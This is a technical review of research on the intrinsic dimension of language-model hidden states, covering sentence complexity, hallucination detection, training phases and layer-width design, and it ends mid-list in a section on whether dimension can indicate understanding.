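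Centre-embedded sentences are hard for people because several words separate a subject, such as "the potters", from its verb. The estimated dimension was higher for these sentences than for right-branching ones only until the generic peak, or slightly beyond it in Pythia. After that the curves merged, and in four models the right-branching sentences had the higher estimates. The researchers suggest that this reversal occurs because the last token, "waiting", is inside the relative clause in the right-branching sentence and outside it in the centre-embedded one. If so, the reversal depends on the position of the measured token rather than the difficulty of the sentence.

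Length cannot explain the first two contrasts, because the sentences in each pair have the same number of words. Vocabulary is also unlikely to explain them, since one contrast changes only the conjunction and the other only the word order. The ambiguous and unambiguous sentences are less well matched, because they contain different nouns.

The researchers did not control for surprisal. The more complex sentences had higher average surprisal in every model and contrast, by 0.24 to 0.76 nats per token for subordination, 0.14 to 0.40 for centre-embedding and 0.02 to 0.11 for ambiguity. Surprisal alone cannot explain the late reversal, because centre-embedded sentences had higher surprisal even in the four models where their estimated dimension ended up lower. It could still explain much of the effect of subordination.

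The researchers also measured the information imbalance between the two versions of a sentence, which was mostly below 0.1, so both versions had nearly the same neighbours. But around the generic peak, subordinated sentences began to predict the neighbours of coordinated ones better than the reverse in five models. This fits the sentences' meanings, since the subordinated version also specifies what the blacksmith is babbling. The same asymmetry can arise whenever one set of representations varies in extra directions, so it is not fully independent of the ID result. Right-branching and centre-embedded sentences, which describe the same events, showed no asymmetry.

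Finally, the researchers removed one layer at a time and counted how often the next-token prediction changed. It tended to change more often for subordinated sentences than for coordinated ones. In four models, predictions changed especially often when the removed layer was in the generic peak. Qwen was most sensitive to removing layers just after the peak, while removing late layers from Gemma affected coordinated sentences more. Comparing the full probability distributions gave similar results. This check was useful because a subordinated sentence may leave several next tokens almost equally likely, so that a small disturbance changes which comes first. For the other two contrasts, removing layers affected both versions about equally.

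### Independent choices in an artificial grammar

The number of independent variables in ordinary text is unknown. Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime*, controlled this number by generating 17-word sentences from a template with 12 open slots and 50 possible words for each. In one set of sentences, every slot varied independently. In the others, they tied neighbouring slots in groups of two, three or four so that, for example, each adjective always came with the same noun. This left six, four or three independent choices without changing how often each word occurred. They call a set more compositional if it allows more combinations.

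The tests covered Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and seven sizes of Pythia. In the trained models, sets of sentences with more independent word choices had higher TwoNN estimates at every layer. Length and word frequency were the same in all the sets, so they are unlikely to explain the difference. Surprisal is also an unlikely cause, because the model processes each sentence separately and cannot detect which words the researchers tied together.

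However, the result is weak evidence of understanding. The sets kept the same order when Lee and colleagues shuffled the words within each sentence, although the gaps between them were smaller. The order also appeared early in training, before the models were good at language tasks. A system that only preserved the differences between its inputs could produce the same order.

Shuffling made the TwoNN estimates of nonlinear dimension collapse but raised the linear dimension, measured as the number of principal components needed to cover 99% of the variance. Lee and colleagues conclude that nonlinear dimension reflects meaning and linear dimension reflects form. They also compressed each set with gzip and used the compressed size as a measure of surface complexity. In Pythia-6.9B, this size had a rank correlation of 0.92 with linear dimension and 0.01 with the TwoNN estimate.

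Nonlinear dimension can be sensitive to form despite the near-zero correlation. Within both the coherent and the shuffled sets, more independent choices raised the file size and the TwoNN estimate. But shuffling raised the file size and lowered the estimate. These trends can cancel out when all the sets go into one correlation.

Shuffling also changed the final words. A coherent sentence always ended in one of 50 nouns, while a shuffled one could end in any of the roughly 600 words in the grammar. This greater variety could by itself add linear directions. It could also lower the TwoNN estimate, as Osman and colleagues found for clouds in which neighbours share a final word. However, ID also dropped when Cheng, Doimo and colleagues shuffled ordinary text, which left the final words about as varied. To test whether the rise in linear dimension reflects form in general, researchers could shuffle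 everything except the final word.

### Scientific prose and fiction

Pedashenko, Kushnareva and colleagues (2026) found in *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts* that scientific articles have low ID estimates, although they should have high ones if ID measured how hard a text is for people. They estimated the dimension of within-prompt clouds using persistent homology dimension, which tracks how points join into connected groups as the distance allowed between them grows. They used only the last layer of each model, so their results do not concern the ID peak.

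Scientific and technical texts had average estimated dimensions of 7.5 to 8, and news and encyclopedia articles 8 to 9. Essays, opinion pieces and stories had 9 to 10.5. The order was nearly the same in Gemma-2-2B, Qwen-2.5-1.5B and RoBERTa.

Vocabulary could explain much of this. The estimates were higher for texts with more varied words and lower for texts whose sentences repeated one another's words, while syntax had little effect. Scientific articles repeat technical terms, while stories keep introducing new words. When the researchers destroyed the meaning of texts but kept the pattern of repetition, the estimates stayed about the same.

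Length is a less likely explanation, because the researchers excluded texts under 150 tokens and found that the estimates were stable above that length. Surprisal is also an unlikely explanation, since it was nearly uncorrelated with the estimates once the researchers controlled for length. Viswanathan and colleagues had found a clear correlation, but they used a different model, a different estimator and longer texts.

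The estimated dimension did increase with difficulty when the content varied less. For 189 texts, each in three versions, the average rose from 9.5 for the elementary versions to 12.5 for the advanced ones. The versions probably also differ in vocabulary.

Pedashenko and colleagues also claim that features of a text cause its estimated dimension to rise or fall. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks hidden states down into features people can often interpret, and looked for features that correlated with the estimated dimension. Strengthening a feature while the model wrote made its text more personal or more academic. This shows that the feature affects style, but it doesn't show that the feature changes the dimension.

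A more direct test had mixed results. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote 40 human texts to match the style associated with each feature. Average ID estimates rose for the personal and narrative styles, as expected. For the academic styles, some rose, some fell and some hardly changed. The researchers warn against using ID as a general measure of difficulty.

### Settling on an answer

Multiple-choice questions can show the layer at which a model settles on an answer. Joshi and colleagues gave 28 models questions on grammar, news topics, school and university subjects, sentiment, and cause and effect. They applied each model's final scoring step to the last-token hidden state at every layer and counted how often this gave the right letter.

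The intrinsic dimension (ID) estimates for the MLP outputs formed a hump across layers only where accuracy rose well above a baseline. On science and mathematics questions, accuracy rose most sharply after the ID peak. Joshi and colleagues suggest that the model first expands its representation of the question and then compresses it as it reaches an answer, though they describe the evidence as correlational.

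The pattern is less consistent than this summary suggests. On cause-and-effect questions, accuracy jumped as intrinsic dimension (ID) clearly fell. But the researchers describe a flatter ID curve for science and mathematics, with no prominent compression and a steady rise in accuracy. In a separate arithmetic task, larger Pythia models began to answer correctly just after the estimated ID of the residual stream reached a low point, not a peak.

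A fall in dimension may also show only that the model has chosen an answer, whether or not it is right. When the model is about to output A, B, C or D, its last-token hidden state needs to encode few other distinctions, whichever letter it outputs. The final-layer results fit this explanation. Among Llama models, lower final-layer estimates were associated with higher accuracy, though the strength of the association varied by dataset. Among all the models that beat the baseline, there was no correlation.

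Adding solved examples to the prompt also lowered the final-layer estimate, which Joshi and colleagues interpret as more efficient compression. But if the same examples came before every question, they made the prompts longer and more alike, which could lower the estimate even if the model's decisions did not improve.

### True and false answers

The studies above give one estimate for a whole cloud. Yin, Srinivasa and Chang (2024), in *Characterizing Truthfulness in Large Language Model Generations with Local Intrinsic Dimension*, estimated a separate dimension for each answer to test whether the dimension could be used to detect false answers. They collected 2,000 answers from Llama-2 for each of four question sets, and applied MLE to each answer's last hidden state and its 500 nearest neighbours.

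False answers had higher estimated intrinsic dimensions than true ones. On the general-knowledge questions in TriviaQA, the averages were 12.4 for false answers and 9.4 for true answers. On CoQA, where the model answers questions about a passage, they were 16.6 and 14.5.

A common measure of such detectors is the AUROC, the chance that a random false answer scores higher than a random true one. Guessing gives 0.5. In the 7-billion-weight model, local dimension had an average AUROC of 0.75 without solved examples, compared with 0.69 for the best method based on the model's uncertainty.

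Yin and colleagues suggest that a true answer resembles human writing, while a false one mixes the human-written prompt with text typical of the model. They support this with a few examples in which the model was given the first half of a correct answer and wrote the rest. These mixed answers usually had a higher estimated dimension than answers written entirely by a human or by the model.

A simpler explanation is that the method detects unusual answers. An answer far from all the others has neighbours at nearly equal distances, which gives a high dimension estimate. The neighbourhood the method treats as local also covered a quarter of the answers, and detection kept improving as the neighbourhood grew towards the whole set.

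Answer length could also have affected the results. The researchers counted an answer as true if its wording overlapped enough with a reference answer, so a correct answer with many extra words could count as false. They report similar results with other ways of judging truth.

Two later tests found almost no signal. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, applied the method to two newer models and used another language model to judge any answer that did not exactly match the reference. Three of their question sets were among those in the original study:

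| Questions | Llama-2-7B (Yin and colleagues) | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (Wang, Cao and colleagues) | Mistral-7B-Instruct (Wang, Cao and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| HotpotQA | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| TriviaQA | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The low scores were partly due to using the final token. Llama often kept writing after it had answered, repeating itself or changing the subject, so its last hidden state might have little to do with the answer. But this cannot be the main reason, because Mistral usually stopped after one sentence and its scores were nearly as low.

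The models' hidden states contained information about truth. Classifiers that Wang, Cao and colleagues trained on a single layer reached average AUROCs of 0.73 for Llama and 0.85 for Mistral. Using the hidden state at the end of the first sentence markedly improved detection but hardly changed the chosen layer's ID estimate.

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, show why an ID estimate can miss this information. They gave 11 models correct and incorrect answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. Local dimension distinguished correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of only 0.51 to 0.58, while a linear probe reached 0.80 to 0.97. They matched the probe by projecting the hidden states onto just two to eight well-chosen directions and checking whether each state was closer to the average for correct answers or the average for incorrect ones.

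Correct and incorrect answers therefore differ mainly in where their hidden states lie. Moving a set of points together doesn't change the distances between them, so its dimension stays the same. Cho and colleagues also checked that answer length did not explain the probe's success. However, their test does not address the mixing hypothesis, because they supplied the answers instead of letting the models write them.

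### Richness or confusion

Yin and colleagues interpret high dimension as a sign of error when they compare answers. But when they fine-tuned Llama-2 to follow instructions, the average local dimension rose along with accuracy, and they suggest that the representations had become richer.

The other studies divide in a similar way. Lee and colleagues attribute high nonlinear dimension to meaningful combinations of words, and *Tracing the complexity profiles* attributes it to the processing of nested clauses. Cheng, Kervadec and Baroni instead associate it with text that the model predicts badly. Pedashenko and colleagues found failures at both extremes, with very low estimates for text stuck in a loop and very high ones for disconnected fragments.

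Each of these interpretations can be correct in its own setting, because useful and useless variation both raise the estimated dimension. The small increase for ambiguous sentences could come from useful variation, if the model is keeping both possible meanings available, or from useless variation, if its representation has become less stable. *Tracing the complexity profiles* leaves both possibilities open, but a probe could test whether the hidden states still contain both meanings at the layers where the estimate is higher.

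## Training, pruning and the uses of the profile

Most of the evidence so far consists of correlations across the layers of a finished model. Two other kinds of experiment test the link between dimension and ability more strictly. Some researchers track a dimension measure during training and check whether it changes when the model's abilities do. Others use the profile to decide how large each layer should be, and compare the result with a model whose layers are all the same size.

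### Expansion and contraction in pretraining

In pretraining, the long first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Its average error falls almost steadily, but Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) found in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* that the spread of its hidden states changes unevenly. They ran 15,000 web texts through saved copies of Pythia and OLMo-2 models and measured the clouds of last-token hidden states, mainly at the last layer.

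Both of their measures are linear. RankMe is the effective rank, exp(H), defined earlier. αReQ describes how quickly the variances shrink when they are ranked from largest to smallest:

λ_i ∝ i^(−α)

A larger α means a few directions dominate. With 4,096 coordinates, an α of 1 gives an effective rank of about 430, and an α of 2 gives about 5.

The effective rank collapsed at the very start of training, then grew two- to threefold, then shrank again as the variance concentrated in the leading directions. These phases came in the same order in both model families and in intermediate layers. OLMo-2 7B later showed signs of a further expansion and contraction.

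Li and colleagues link the expansion to memorising short phrases. They compared Pythia's probabilities with those of a lookup model, which predicts each token from the longest preceding string that occurs in the training text. Agreement between the two grew during the expansion and peaked near its end. Accuracy on multiple-choice science questions rose during both the expansion and the contraction. Accuracy on TriviaQA, where the model must produce the answer, rose mostly during the contraction, which the researchers attribute to learning from longer contexts. But TriviaQA also tests recall of facts, and rare facts may take longer to learn.

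In the Pythia checkpoints that Cheng and colleagues studied, ID estimates rose at every layer as training went on. Late in training, these models compress their representations as measured by effective rank, but not as measured by the ID estimate.

Li and colleagues also reproduced the phases in a small linear model, but only when some tokens were more common than others and the hidden states had fewer coordinates than there were tokens. The model first separated the common tokens, and its representations expanded. When it later separated the rare ones, it had no unused directions left, so it stored them mostly along directions that were already strong. When either condition was missing, the representations only expanded. Uneven token frequencies and limited width alone can therefore cause a contraction, which doesn't necessarily mean that the model has learned a more compact description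 of language.

### Instruction tuning and reinforcement learning

After pretraining, developers train a model further to make it a useful assistant. Li and colleagues followed the Tülu 3.1 version of Llama-3.1-8B through three stages of this training. Effective rank rose while the model learned from example answers and again while it learned to prefer the better of two answers. It fell during reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers to problems that a program could check, such as mathematics problems.

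The reinforcement learning also made the model reach its usual solutions more reliably but find fewer unusual ones. On competition mathematics, the researchers counted a problem as solved if any attempt was correct. After 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning, the model solved more problems than its starting version with 16 attempts per problem, but fewer with 256.

Li and colleagues call their findings "primarily correlational". Rewarding particular answers could narrow both the outputs and the hidden states without either causing the other. The evidence on this stage also comes from one model.

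### Local dimension in fine-tuning and grokking

Nonlinear estimates also change when a model learns a particular task. Ruppik and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, pooled the tokens of many texts and sampled up to 60,000 hidden states from the last layer. They applied TwoNN separately to each state's 128 nearest neighbours and averaged the results.

Fine-tuning RoBERTa on a set of dialogues lowered the local dimension estimates for new dialogues from the same set by 1.19 standard deviations. For Reddit comments and Wikipedia articles, the estimates changed by at most 0.1 standard deviations. The drop appeared at every layer. In GPT-2, fine-tuning on Wikipedia raised the estimates for the other two datasets. The local dimension could therefore help to detect what data a model was fine-tuned on.

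The grokking experiment is a clearer test because it is easy to see when the model begins to generalise. Ruppik and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 197, using between 10% and 50% of all possible sums. In every run, the model soon got nearly all its training sums right. The models trained on 10% and 15% of the sums did not generalise to the rest within 60,000 steps, while the others did.

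The mean local dimension of the training data first rose in all runs, then fell in those that generalised and stayed roughly flat in the two that failed. Ruppik and colleagues say the drop predicts grokking, although it coincided with the improvement on unseen sums and did not clearly precede it. The drop is still useful because it can be detected from the training data alone, on which accuracy looked the same in all runs.

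Their other experiments suggest, as a rule of thumb, that training is still helping while the estimate falls and that a later rise is a sign of overfitting. For a model that tracks what a user wants in a dialogue, accuracy stopped improving at about the time the estimate levelled off. For a model that recognises emotions, the estimate dropped from 9.9 to 7.3 in one pass through the data, then climbed back to about 8 while the error on new examples grew. However, the model got better at recognising rare emotions during the first part of that climb, so it was still learning something useful after the estimate began to rise.

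Ruppik and colleagues recommend following changes within one model and advise against comparing the absolute values of different models.

### Fine-tuning or examples in the prompt

A model can also adapt to a task without changing its weights if the prompt includes solved examples. Janapati and Ji (2025), in *A Comparative Study of Learning Paradigms in Large Language Models*, compared this method with fine-tuning on eight datasets. They used Llama and Mistral models with 7 to 13 billion weights, applied TwoNN to last-token clouds of 5,000 prompts, and averaged the estimates over the layers.

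During fine-tuning, the average estimate sometimes fell at first but generally rose later. The models trained for 15 passes over only 1,000 examples and tended to overfit after about four passes, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the rule of thumb of Ruppik and colleagues. Based on the emotion experiment, one would expect a fall followed by a rise. The agreement is only loose, because large gains in accuracy on new questions sometimes came with a falling estimate and sometimes with a rising one.

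Putting five examples in the prompt raised the average estimate of intrinsic dimension by about 13 compared with no examples, while fine-tuning raised it by only 0.6. The fine-tuned models were nevertheless more accurate on every dataset, so a higher estimate does not imply a more capable model. On QNLI, where the model judges whether a sentence answers a question, fine-tuned models were right 76% of the time, compared with 59% for models given ten examples in the prompt.

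Much of this gap may arise because each prompt with examples contained its own random selection of them, so these prompts differed from one another in more ways than those without examples. This could also explain a conflict with Doimo and colleagues, who found that fine-tuned models often had the higher estimates. In their study, all the questions on a subject shared the same few examples, which would have added much less variation.

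The estimate rose with the number of examples up to about five to ten, then levelled off or fell. In five of six experiments, the number of examples with the highest estimate gave the best or nearly the best accuracy. Janapati and Ji suggest using the peak to choose how many examples to include. But accuracy also levelled off, so many other choices would have come close to the best accuracy.

### Layer widths from principal components

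A more demanding test of the profile is to build a model that matches it. If the profile shows how much capacity each layer needs, this model should do better than an ordinary one of the same size. Kim (2026), in *Measuring Layer-wise Intrinsic Dimensionality of FFNs in LLMs via PCA*, tried this with the MLP, which expands each hidden state into a much wider vector and then projects it back. Nearly all language models give this vector the same width in every layer.

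Kim recorded the wide vectors for about 100,000 tokens, found their principal components, and counted how many it takes to rebuild the vectors accurately. If h is a vector and ĥ_d is its reconstruction from the average vector and the first d components, the dimension of a layer is

d_θ = the smallest d for which the average of cos(h, ĥ_d) is at least θ

with θ set to 0.99. The cosine ignores errors of length, which matter less because later layers rescale their input anyway.

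Kim measured intrinsic dimension across the layers of 58 models from 14 families, with 70 million to 72 billion weights. In 76% of the models, the middle third of the layers had a higher average dimension, relative to width, than the outer thirds. The profile across layers was nearly the same for English and Chinese text, and a model with random weights did not show it.

This profile resembles the ID profile but measures a different quantity. The vectors of Qwen2.5-3B needed about 6,700 of 11,008 components on average, hundreds of times more than a typical ID estimate. Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B were among the exceptions to the middle-heavy shape, although both have a clear ID peak in the middle layers.

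To test whether the profile is useful, Kim used distillation, in which a smaller "student" model learns to reproduce the output probabilities of a larger "teacher". Each student began as a copy of its teacher with narrower MLPs. One student's widths followed the teacher's profile, another had the same width everywhere, and a third had the profile turned upside down, so that the layers with the highest dimension were the narrowest. All three had the same total width. After about 1.6 billion tokens of training, Kim tested them on five sets of questions about knowledge and common sense:

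| Teacher | Unevenness of the profile | Average score with profile widths | Lead over uniform widths | Lead over inverted widths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.192 | 67.5 | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.188 | 60.1 | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.124 | 54.2 | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.105 | 61.8 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

(Unevenness is the standard deviation, across layers, of the dimension divided by the width.)

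Students with inverted widths did worst for all four teachers, so the benefit does not come from uneven widths alone. A middle-heavy shape is not always enough either. When Kim gave a Llama-3-8B student the profile of Qwen3-8B, it scored slightly below the uniform student. For Qwen2.5-3B, the ranking of the students also stayed the same when they learned from ordinary text without a teacher.

The size of the benefit is less certain. It was larger for teachers with more uneven profiles, as expected, but this pattern rests on only four teachers, and the two with the largest gains belong to the same family. For three smaller teachers, of 1 to 1.5 billion weights, the lead was below 0.6 points, which Kim does not count as an effect. The uneven student of Qwen2.5-3B also ran 5% slower than the uniform one.

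The usual rule keeps enough components to cover a fixed share of the variance. On Gemma-3-4B, this rule cut one middle layer from 10,240 units to 128 because a single direction held most of the layer's variance. The resulting student scored 52.6, below even the uniform student's 53.4. The other directions in that layer had little variance, but the model's performance evidently depended on them, which supports the earlier caution about matrix entropy.

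### Expert sizes from TwoNN

Wang and colleagues used the ID profile to design mixture-of-experts models in which each expert receives a compressed version of the hidden state. They made the experts smaller in the first third of the layers, where the TwoNN estimate is low, and larger in the rest. The layers with larger experts had fewer of them, so computation and the number of weights stayed nearly the same in every layer.

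They trained these models from scratch and compared them with others that arranged the same two kinds of layer differently. The table gives the average surprisal on new text, so lower is better:

| Arrangement, from the first layers to the last | 3.4 billion weights | 8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Small experts throughout | 2.2391 | 2.1041 |
| Large experts throughout | 2.2305 | 2.1038 |
| Small, then large (follows the ID profile) | 2.2234 | 2.0956 |
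| Large, then small (same number of each kind) | 2.2433 | 2.1088 |

The differences are small but larger than chance would suggest. When Wang and colleagues trained an ordinary version five times, the standard deviation of its results was 0.0012 for the smaller size and 0.0015 for the larger. The arrangement that follows the profile beat the best uniform one by five to six times those amounts. It also had the highest average score on nine sets of test questions.

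The experiment uses only the profile's low start. Any signal that increases with depth would have led to the same design, and Wang and colleagues leave a comparison with other such signals to future work. They also tried giving the last layer small experts, because its estimate is lower than at the peak, but this made the result slightly worse.

### Different measures put capacity in different places

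Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026), in *Geometry-Guided Layerwise FFN Width Allocation in Transformers*, also used geometry to set MLP widths, but they measured how much each MLP distorts the cloud of tokens. After they corrected for the growing length of the hidden states, the distortion was greatest in the early layers. Small models trained from scratch with several of the resulting designs predicted text better than those with uniform widths.

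Kim's measure gives more capacity mostly to the middle layers, TwoNN to everything after the first third, and the distortion measure to the beginning. All three improved on uniform designs. The results need not conflict, because Kim narrowed trained models, Wang and colleagues resized experts, and Mudarisov and colleagues trained ordinary transformers from the start. But they cannot all have found the single correct profile of how much capacity each layer needs. Each study shows that a network uses its capacity unevenly and that the study's measure can detect some of this. None of them tests whether the layers with more capacity are the ones that represent meaning.

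### Changing the dimension directly

None of these designs sets the ID of a layer. A narrower MLP limits what the MLP can add to the residual stream, but earlier layers' contributions pass through unchanged. Removing a whole layer, as in *Tracing the complexity profiles*, eliminates everything that layer adds to the stream, whatever its dimension.

The closest attempt is a small experiment by Li and colleagues, who kept only the ten principal components with the most variance. Accuracy on four-option science questions fell from 84% to 23% in Pythia-1B and from 97% to 16% in OLMo-2-7B, both below the 25% expected from guessing. Removing the leading components instead made little difference. Accuracy thus depends on many directions with little variance. This is consistent with the models' low ID estimates, because ID does not count linear directions. But discarding directions also discards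 the information they carry, so the experiment cannot show that low dimension itself caused the drop in accuracy.

Other interventions change more than dimension. In *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models*, training a model to predict brain activity changed a layer's content as well as its ID estimate. Preventing a massive activation raises matrix entropy directly, but mostly by changing a single token.

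No published experiment appears to have changed a layer's ID while leaving its content otherwise alone. Researchers could attempt this by adding the TwoNN estimate to the training objective, since the estimate varies smoothly with the distances between points. However, training could raise the estimate without adding any dimensions, by spacing neighbouring points more evenly. Researchers would therefore need to check the result with an estimator that uses angles, and compare the model with one trained under an equally strong constraint that leaves the estimate unchanged.

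## Whether the dimension can indicate understanding

*Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* calls intrinsic dimension (ID) a marker of linguistic complexity, and Cheng and colleagues suggest that ID profiles could serve as a proxy for model quality. A bolder claim would be that an ID estimate indicates whether a model understands its input. The best argument for it has four premises:

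1. Understanding something consists partly in capturing many cases with few variables.
2. An ID estimate counts the variables a layer uses to represent a set of texts.
3. The estimate varies with independent signs of understanding, such as success on tests of grammar and meaning.
4. No simpler factor explains that variation.

If all four hold, ID is a usable indicator of understanding, and a convenient one because measuring it requires no labelled data. A particular dimension would still only be evidence of understanding, as a high temperature is evidence of an infection. Doctors can use temperature this way only because they know which direction is bad and what else can raise it.

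### Few variables for many cases

Wilkenfeld says that one person understands something better than another if they can generate more useful information about it from a shorter, accurate description. The length of a description includes both a general rule and whatever the rule leaves open. For a long sequence of alternating zeros and ones, the rule takes a few words and leaves open only the first digit.

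One objection is that some compression brings no understanding. Wilkenfeld considers a proof that happens to contain a string of similar symbols. A quick rule for the string leaves less of the proof to store, but someone who learns the rule and memorises the rest understands the proof no better. Wilkenfeld replies that people would hardly ever store a proof this way, and that the account concerns understanding in people.

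That reply doesn't help with language models, which may well compress text through patterns that no person would use. For models, the premise must also require that the compression follow the structure of the subject. *Compressing Graphs* accounts for structure by treating the content of understanding as a graph, a network of connected items, that can be compressed. An ID estimate does not describe such connections, so two layers can have the same estimate even if they group the same texts in completely different ways.

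### Dimension and description length

A single coordinate can hold an entire text. Suppose a vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, numbered from 0 to 49,999, and a text consists of the tokens t₁ to t₂₀. The number

x = t₁/50,000 + t₂/50,000² + … + t₂₀/50,000²⁰

is different for every text. All the texts now lie on a line, so their cloud has a dimension of at most 1. But it takes about 312 bits to specify x, exactly as many as to specify the 20 tokens one by one. The dimension is tiny although nothing has become shorter.

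A representation can also have a high estimated dimension but carry little information. If each of 256 items has a random vector with 4,096 normally distributed coordinates as its code, the nearest neighbours of each code are almost equally far from it, and TwoNN should give an estimate of roughly 300. A reader who has the list of codes still needs only eight bits to identify an item.

The number of concepts a model has can also differ from the dimension of its hidden states. Beckmann and Queloz describe superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has coordinates by giving them directions that are only nearly at right angles. (They cite an estimate that 100 dimensions have room for 100,000 directions at 88 to 92 degrees to one another. This is impossible, because with so many directions at least one pair must be more than 5 degrees away from a right angle. In 4,096 dimensions,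 though, two random directions are typically within about one degree of it.)

Any one text activates only a few of these features. If each text activates 20, and their strengths vary independently, a small enough neighbourhood has about 20 dimensions, whether the model has a thousand features or a million. The estimate would then reflect how many features are active in one text, not how many concepts the model has. This might help explain why *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* found almost the same peak dimension for GPT-2 and GPT-2 XL, which has 12 times as many weights. Underestimation at high dimensions could also have narrowed the gap. Whatever the cause, the peaks are too similar to show how the two models differ in understanding.

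The premise therefore needs weakening. Schulte and Rügamer proved that token inputs have dimension zero, so an estimate can plausibly count, at most, the directions in which neighbouring texts differ appreciably at a chosen scale. Those directions may or may not be the variables that explain the subject.

### When both high and low count as success

The third premise is that the estimate varies with signs of understanding, but it doesn't specify whether the estimate rises or falls. Cheng and colleagues associate abstract content with a peak, while Valeriani and colleagues associate it with the lower estimates that follow. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty, writing that whether dimensionality is "a curse or blessing" depends on the learning problem.

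The same measure of dimension can correlate positively with performance in one kind of network and negatively in another. *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (Yadav, 2026) uses a linear measure of dimension and takes the logarithm of the ratio of a network's output dimension to its input dimension. In image networks, this value had a correlation of −0.65 with accuracy, so networks that compressed more tended to do better. In 15 language models tested on news articles, it had a correlation of +0.69 with the quality of the representations. Yadav presents the measures as independent of the domain, but we would need to know the kind of network to tell whether a high ratio was good.

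Wilkenfeld's definition helps explain why low and high ID estimates can both seem like natural signs of understanding. It requires a short description that generates a lot of information, and a low estimate resembles the short description while a high one resembles the information generated. But a language model's stored description is in its weights, and the hidden states are what the model computes from those weights and a text. A compact set of weights could produce hidden states that vary in many ways, so neither a high nor a low ID estimate measures the relation between what a model stores and what it can generate.

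A hypothesis is hard to refute if a result of either sign would support it, especially when researchers can choose what to measure. They might use the height of the peak, the layer where it starts, the lowest estimate after it or the estimate at the last layer, and they can compute each from last-token, averaged-token or within-prompt clouds. That makes 12 possible tests. If ID were unrelated to understanding and the tests were independent, the chance that at least one would give a p-value below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%.

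One way to decide whether a high or a low estimate indicates understanding is to predict that the estimate rises while the model gathers information about the text and falls while it settles on an output. This can be tested only if something other than the ID curve determines when the gathering ends. Otherwise the reasoning is circular, and any curve that rises and then falls would confirm the hypothesis, because a high estimate counts as success before the maximum and a low one after it.

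Probes can supply the independent evidence. The best example is OPT, where intrinsic dimension peaks late and probes for grammar and meaning also succeed late. But OPT is only one model, and researchers still disagree about whether high- or low-dimensional layers carry the most useful content.

### Surprisal, vocabulary, length and norms

Surprisal is the most serious alternative to ID as an explanation. It measures how well a model predicts a text, with lower values meaning better prediction, and it can be computed for a single sentence. *Tracing the complexity profiles* used higher surprisal to confirm that the sentences linguists consider complex were harder for the models too, so a gap in ID between two kinds of sentence may add no information beyond the gap in surprisal. A better test would compare coordinated and subordinated sentences with the same surprisal to see whether the ID gap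 remained.

Surprisal alone cannot explain the dimension estimates. Models predict shuffled text very badly, yet shuffling lowers the last-token estimates, whereas the harder sentences in *Tracing the complexity profiles* raised them.

A difference in dimension may reflect vocabulary rather than understanding. Osman and colleagues cite a study in which open-class words, such as nouns and verbs, occupied higher-dimensional regions than closed-class words, such as prepositions. The study noted that the two groups also differ in diversity but did not control for it. When Osman and colleagues controlled for diversity in their own comparison of nouns with prepositions, the result reversed.

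Text length is easier to control. Longer texts can raise the estimate, but nobody would conclude from this that models understand them better.

The norms of the hidden states have a more limited effect, since the ID estimate doesn't change if they all grow by the same factor. Differences in norm can add at most one dimension, because a norm is a single number. But very large differences can dominate the distances between points and pull the estimate down towards 1. Rescaling all the hidden states to the same norm would show whether this is happening.

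Differences in dimension between models may also reflect how each model was trained. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) reports that effective rank, a linear measure, can stay high while performance gets worse, as it did when small models were trained on too many examples per update. The paper had only 18 models of each size and controlled for four or five training settings. With five controls, a correlation has to exceed about 0.55 to be significant at the 5% level, and most of the paper's correlations were not significant. The paper describes its results as observational.

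### A constant network and a lookup table

An indicator of understanding should not give a good score to a system that clearly understands nothing. One such system is a network that maps every text to the same point. Its cloud has dimension zero, the lowest possible, and it represents every text with no variables. Wilkenfeld's definition excludes this network, because no information about a text can be recovered from a point that all texts share.

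Adding independent random noise to all 4,096 coordinates of this network's representations should make TwoNN return a high estimate, roughly 400 for a sample of 10,000 texts. The size of the noise does not matter, because the estimator uses only ratios of distances. The network still contains no information about its input, so neither a low nor a high estimate is enough to indicate understanding.

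Beckmann and Queloz recall Ned Block's "Blockhead", an imaginary system that seems intelligent because it has memorised a huge table of inputs and outputs. Suppose such a table assigns each text a random code and stores a continuation next to it. The designer can draw the codes from a line, a square or a 20-dimensional cube, which gives dimensions of 1, 2 or 20, and the table will return the same continuations. The dimension therefore depends only on the designer's choice, which has nothing to do with the texts.

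Comparisons can detect the table, though a single estimate cannot. Because its codes are random, ordinary and shuffled texts would give the same estimate apart from chance. Texts that were neighbours in one table would be unrelated in another made independently, so the information imbalance between the tables would be close to 1. In real language models, ID estimates change when the text is shuffled, and separately trained models often have similar neighbours in the layers where ID peaks. These findings are better evidence of learned structure than any particular ID value.

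### Other networks and single texts

Protein and image networks have a similar hump. Ansuini and colleagues created a hump by varying the brightness of images, which the network had to ignore. This counts against the argument that the networks understand proteins and images in their own way and that the hump is a sign of understanding in general.

In the study by Doimo and colleagues, Llama-2-7B went through the same stages as related models but had no clear ID peak. A peak may therefore be neither necessary for sophisticated processing nor sufficient to show it.

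The hardest case is also the most ordinary one. A user may want to know whether a model has understood one particular contract, but one text gives a last-token cloud of one point, which has no dimension to estimate. There are three ways to get a larger cloud, and all of them change the question:

- The tokens of the contract form a within-prompt cloud, if it is long enough. Its dimension describes how the tokens differ from one another, and shuffling changes it in the opposite direction.
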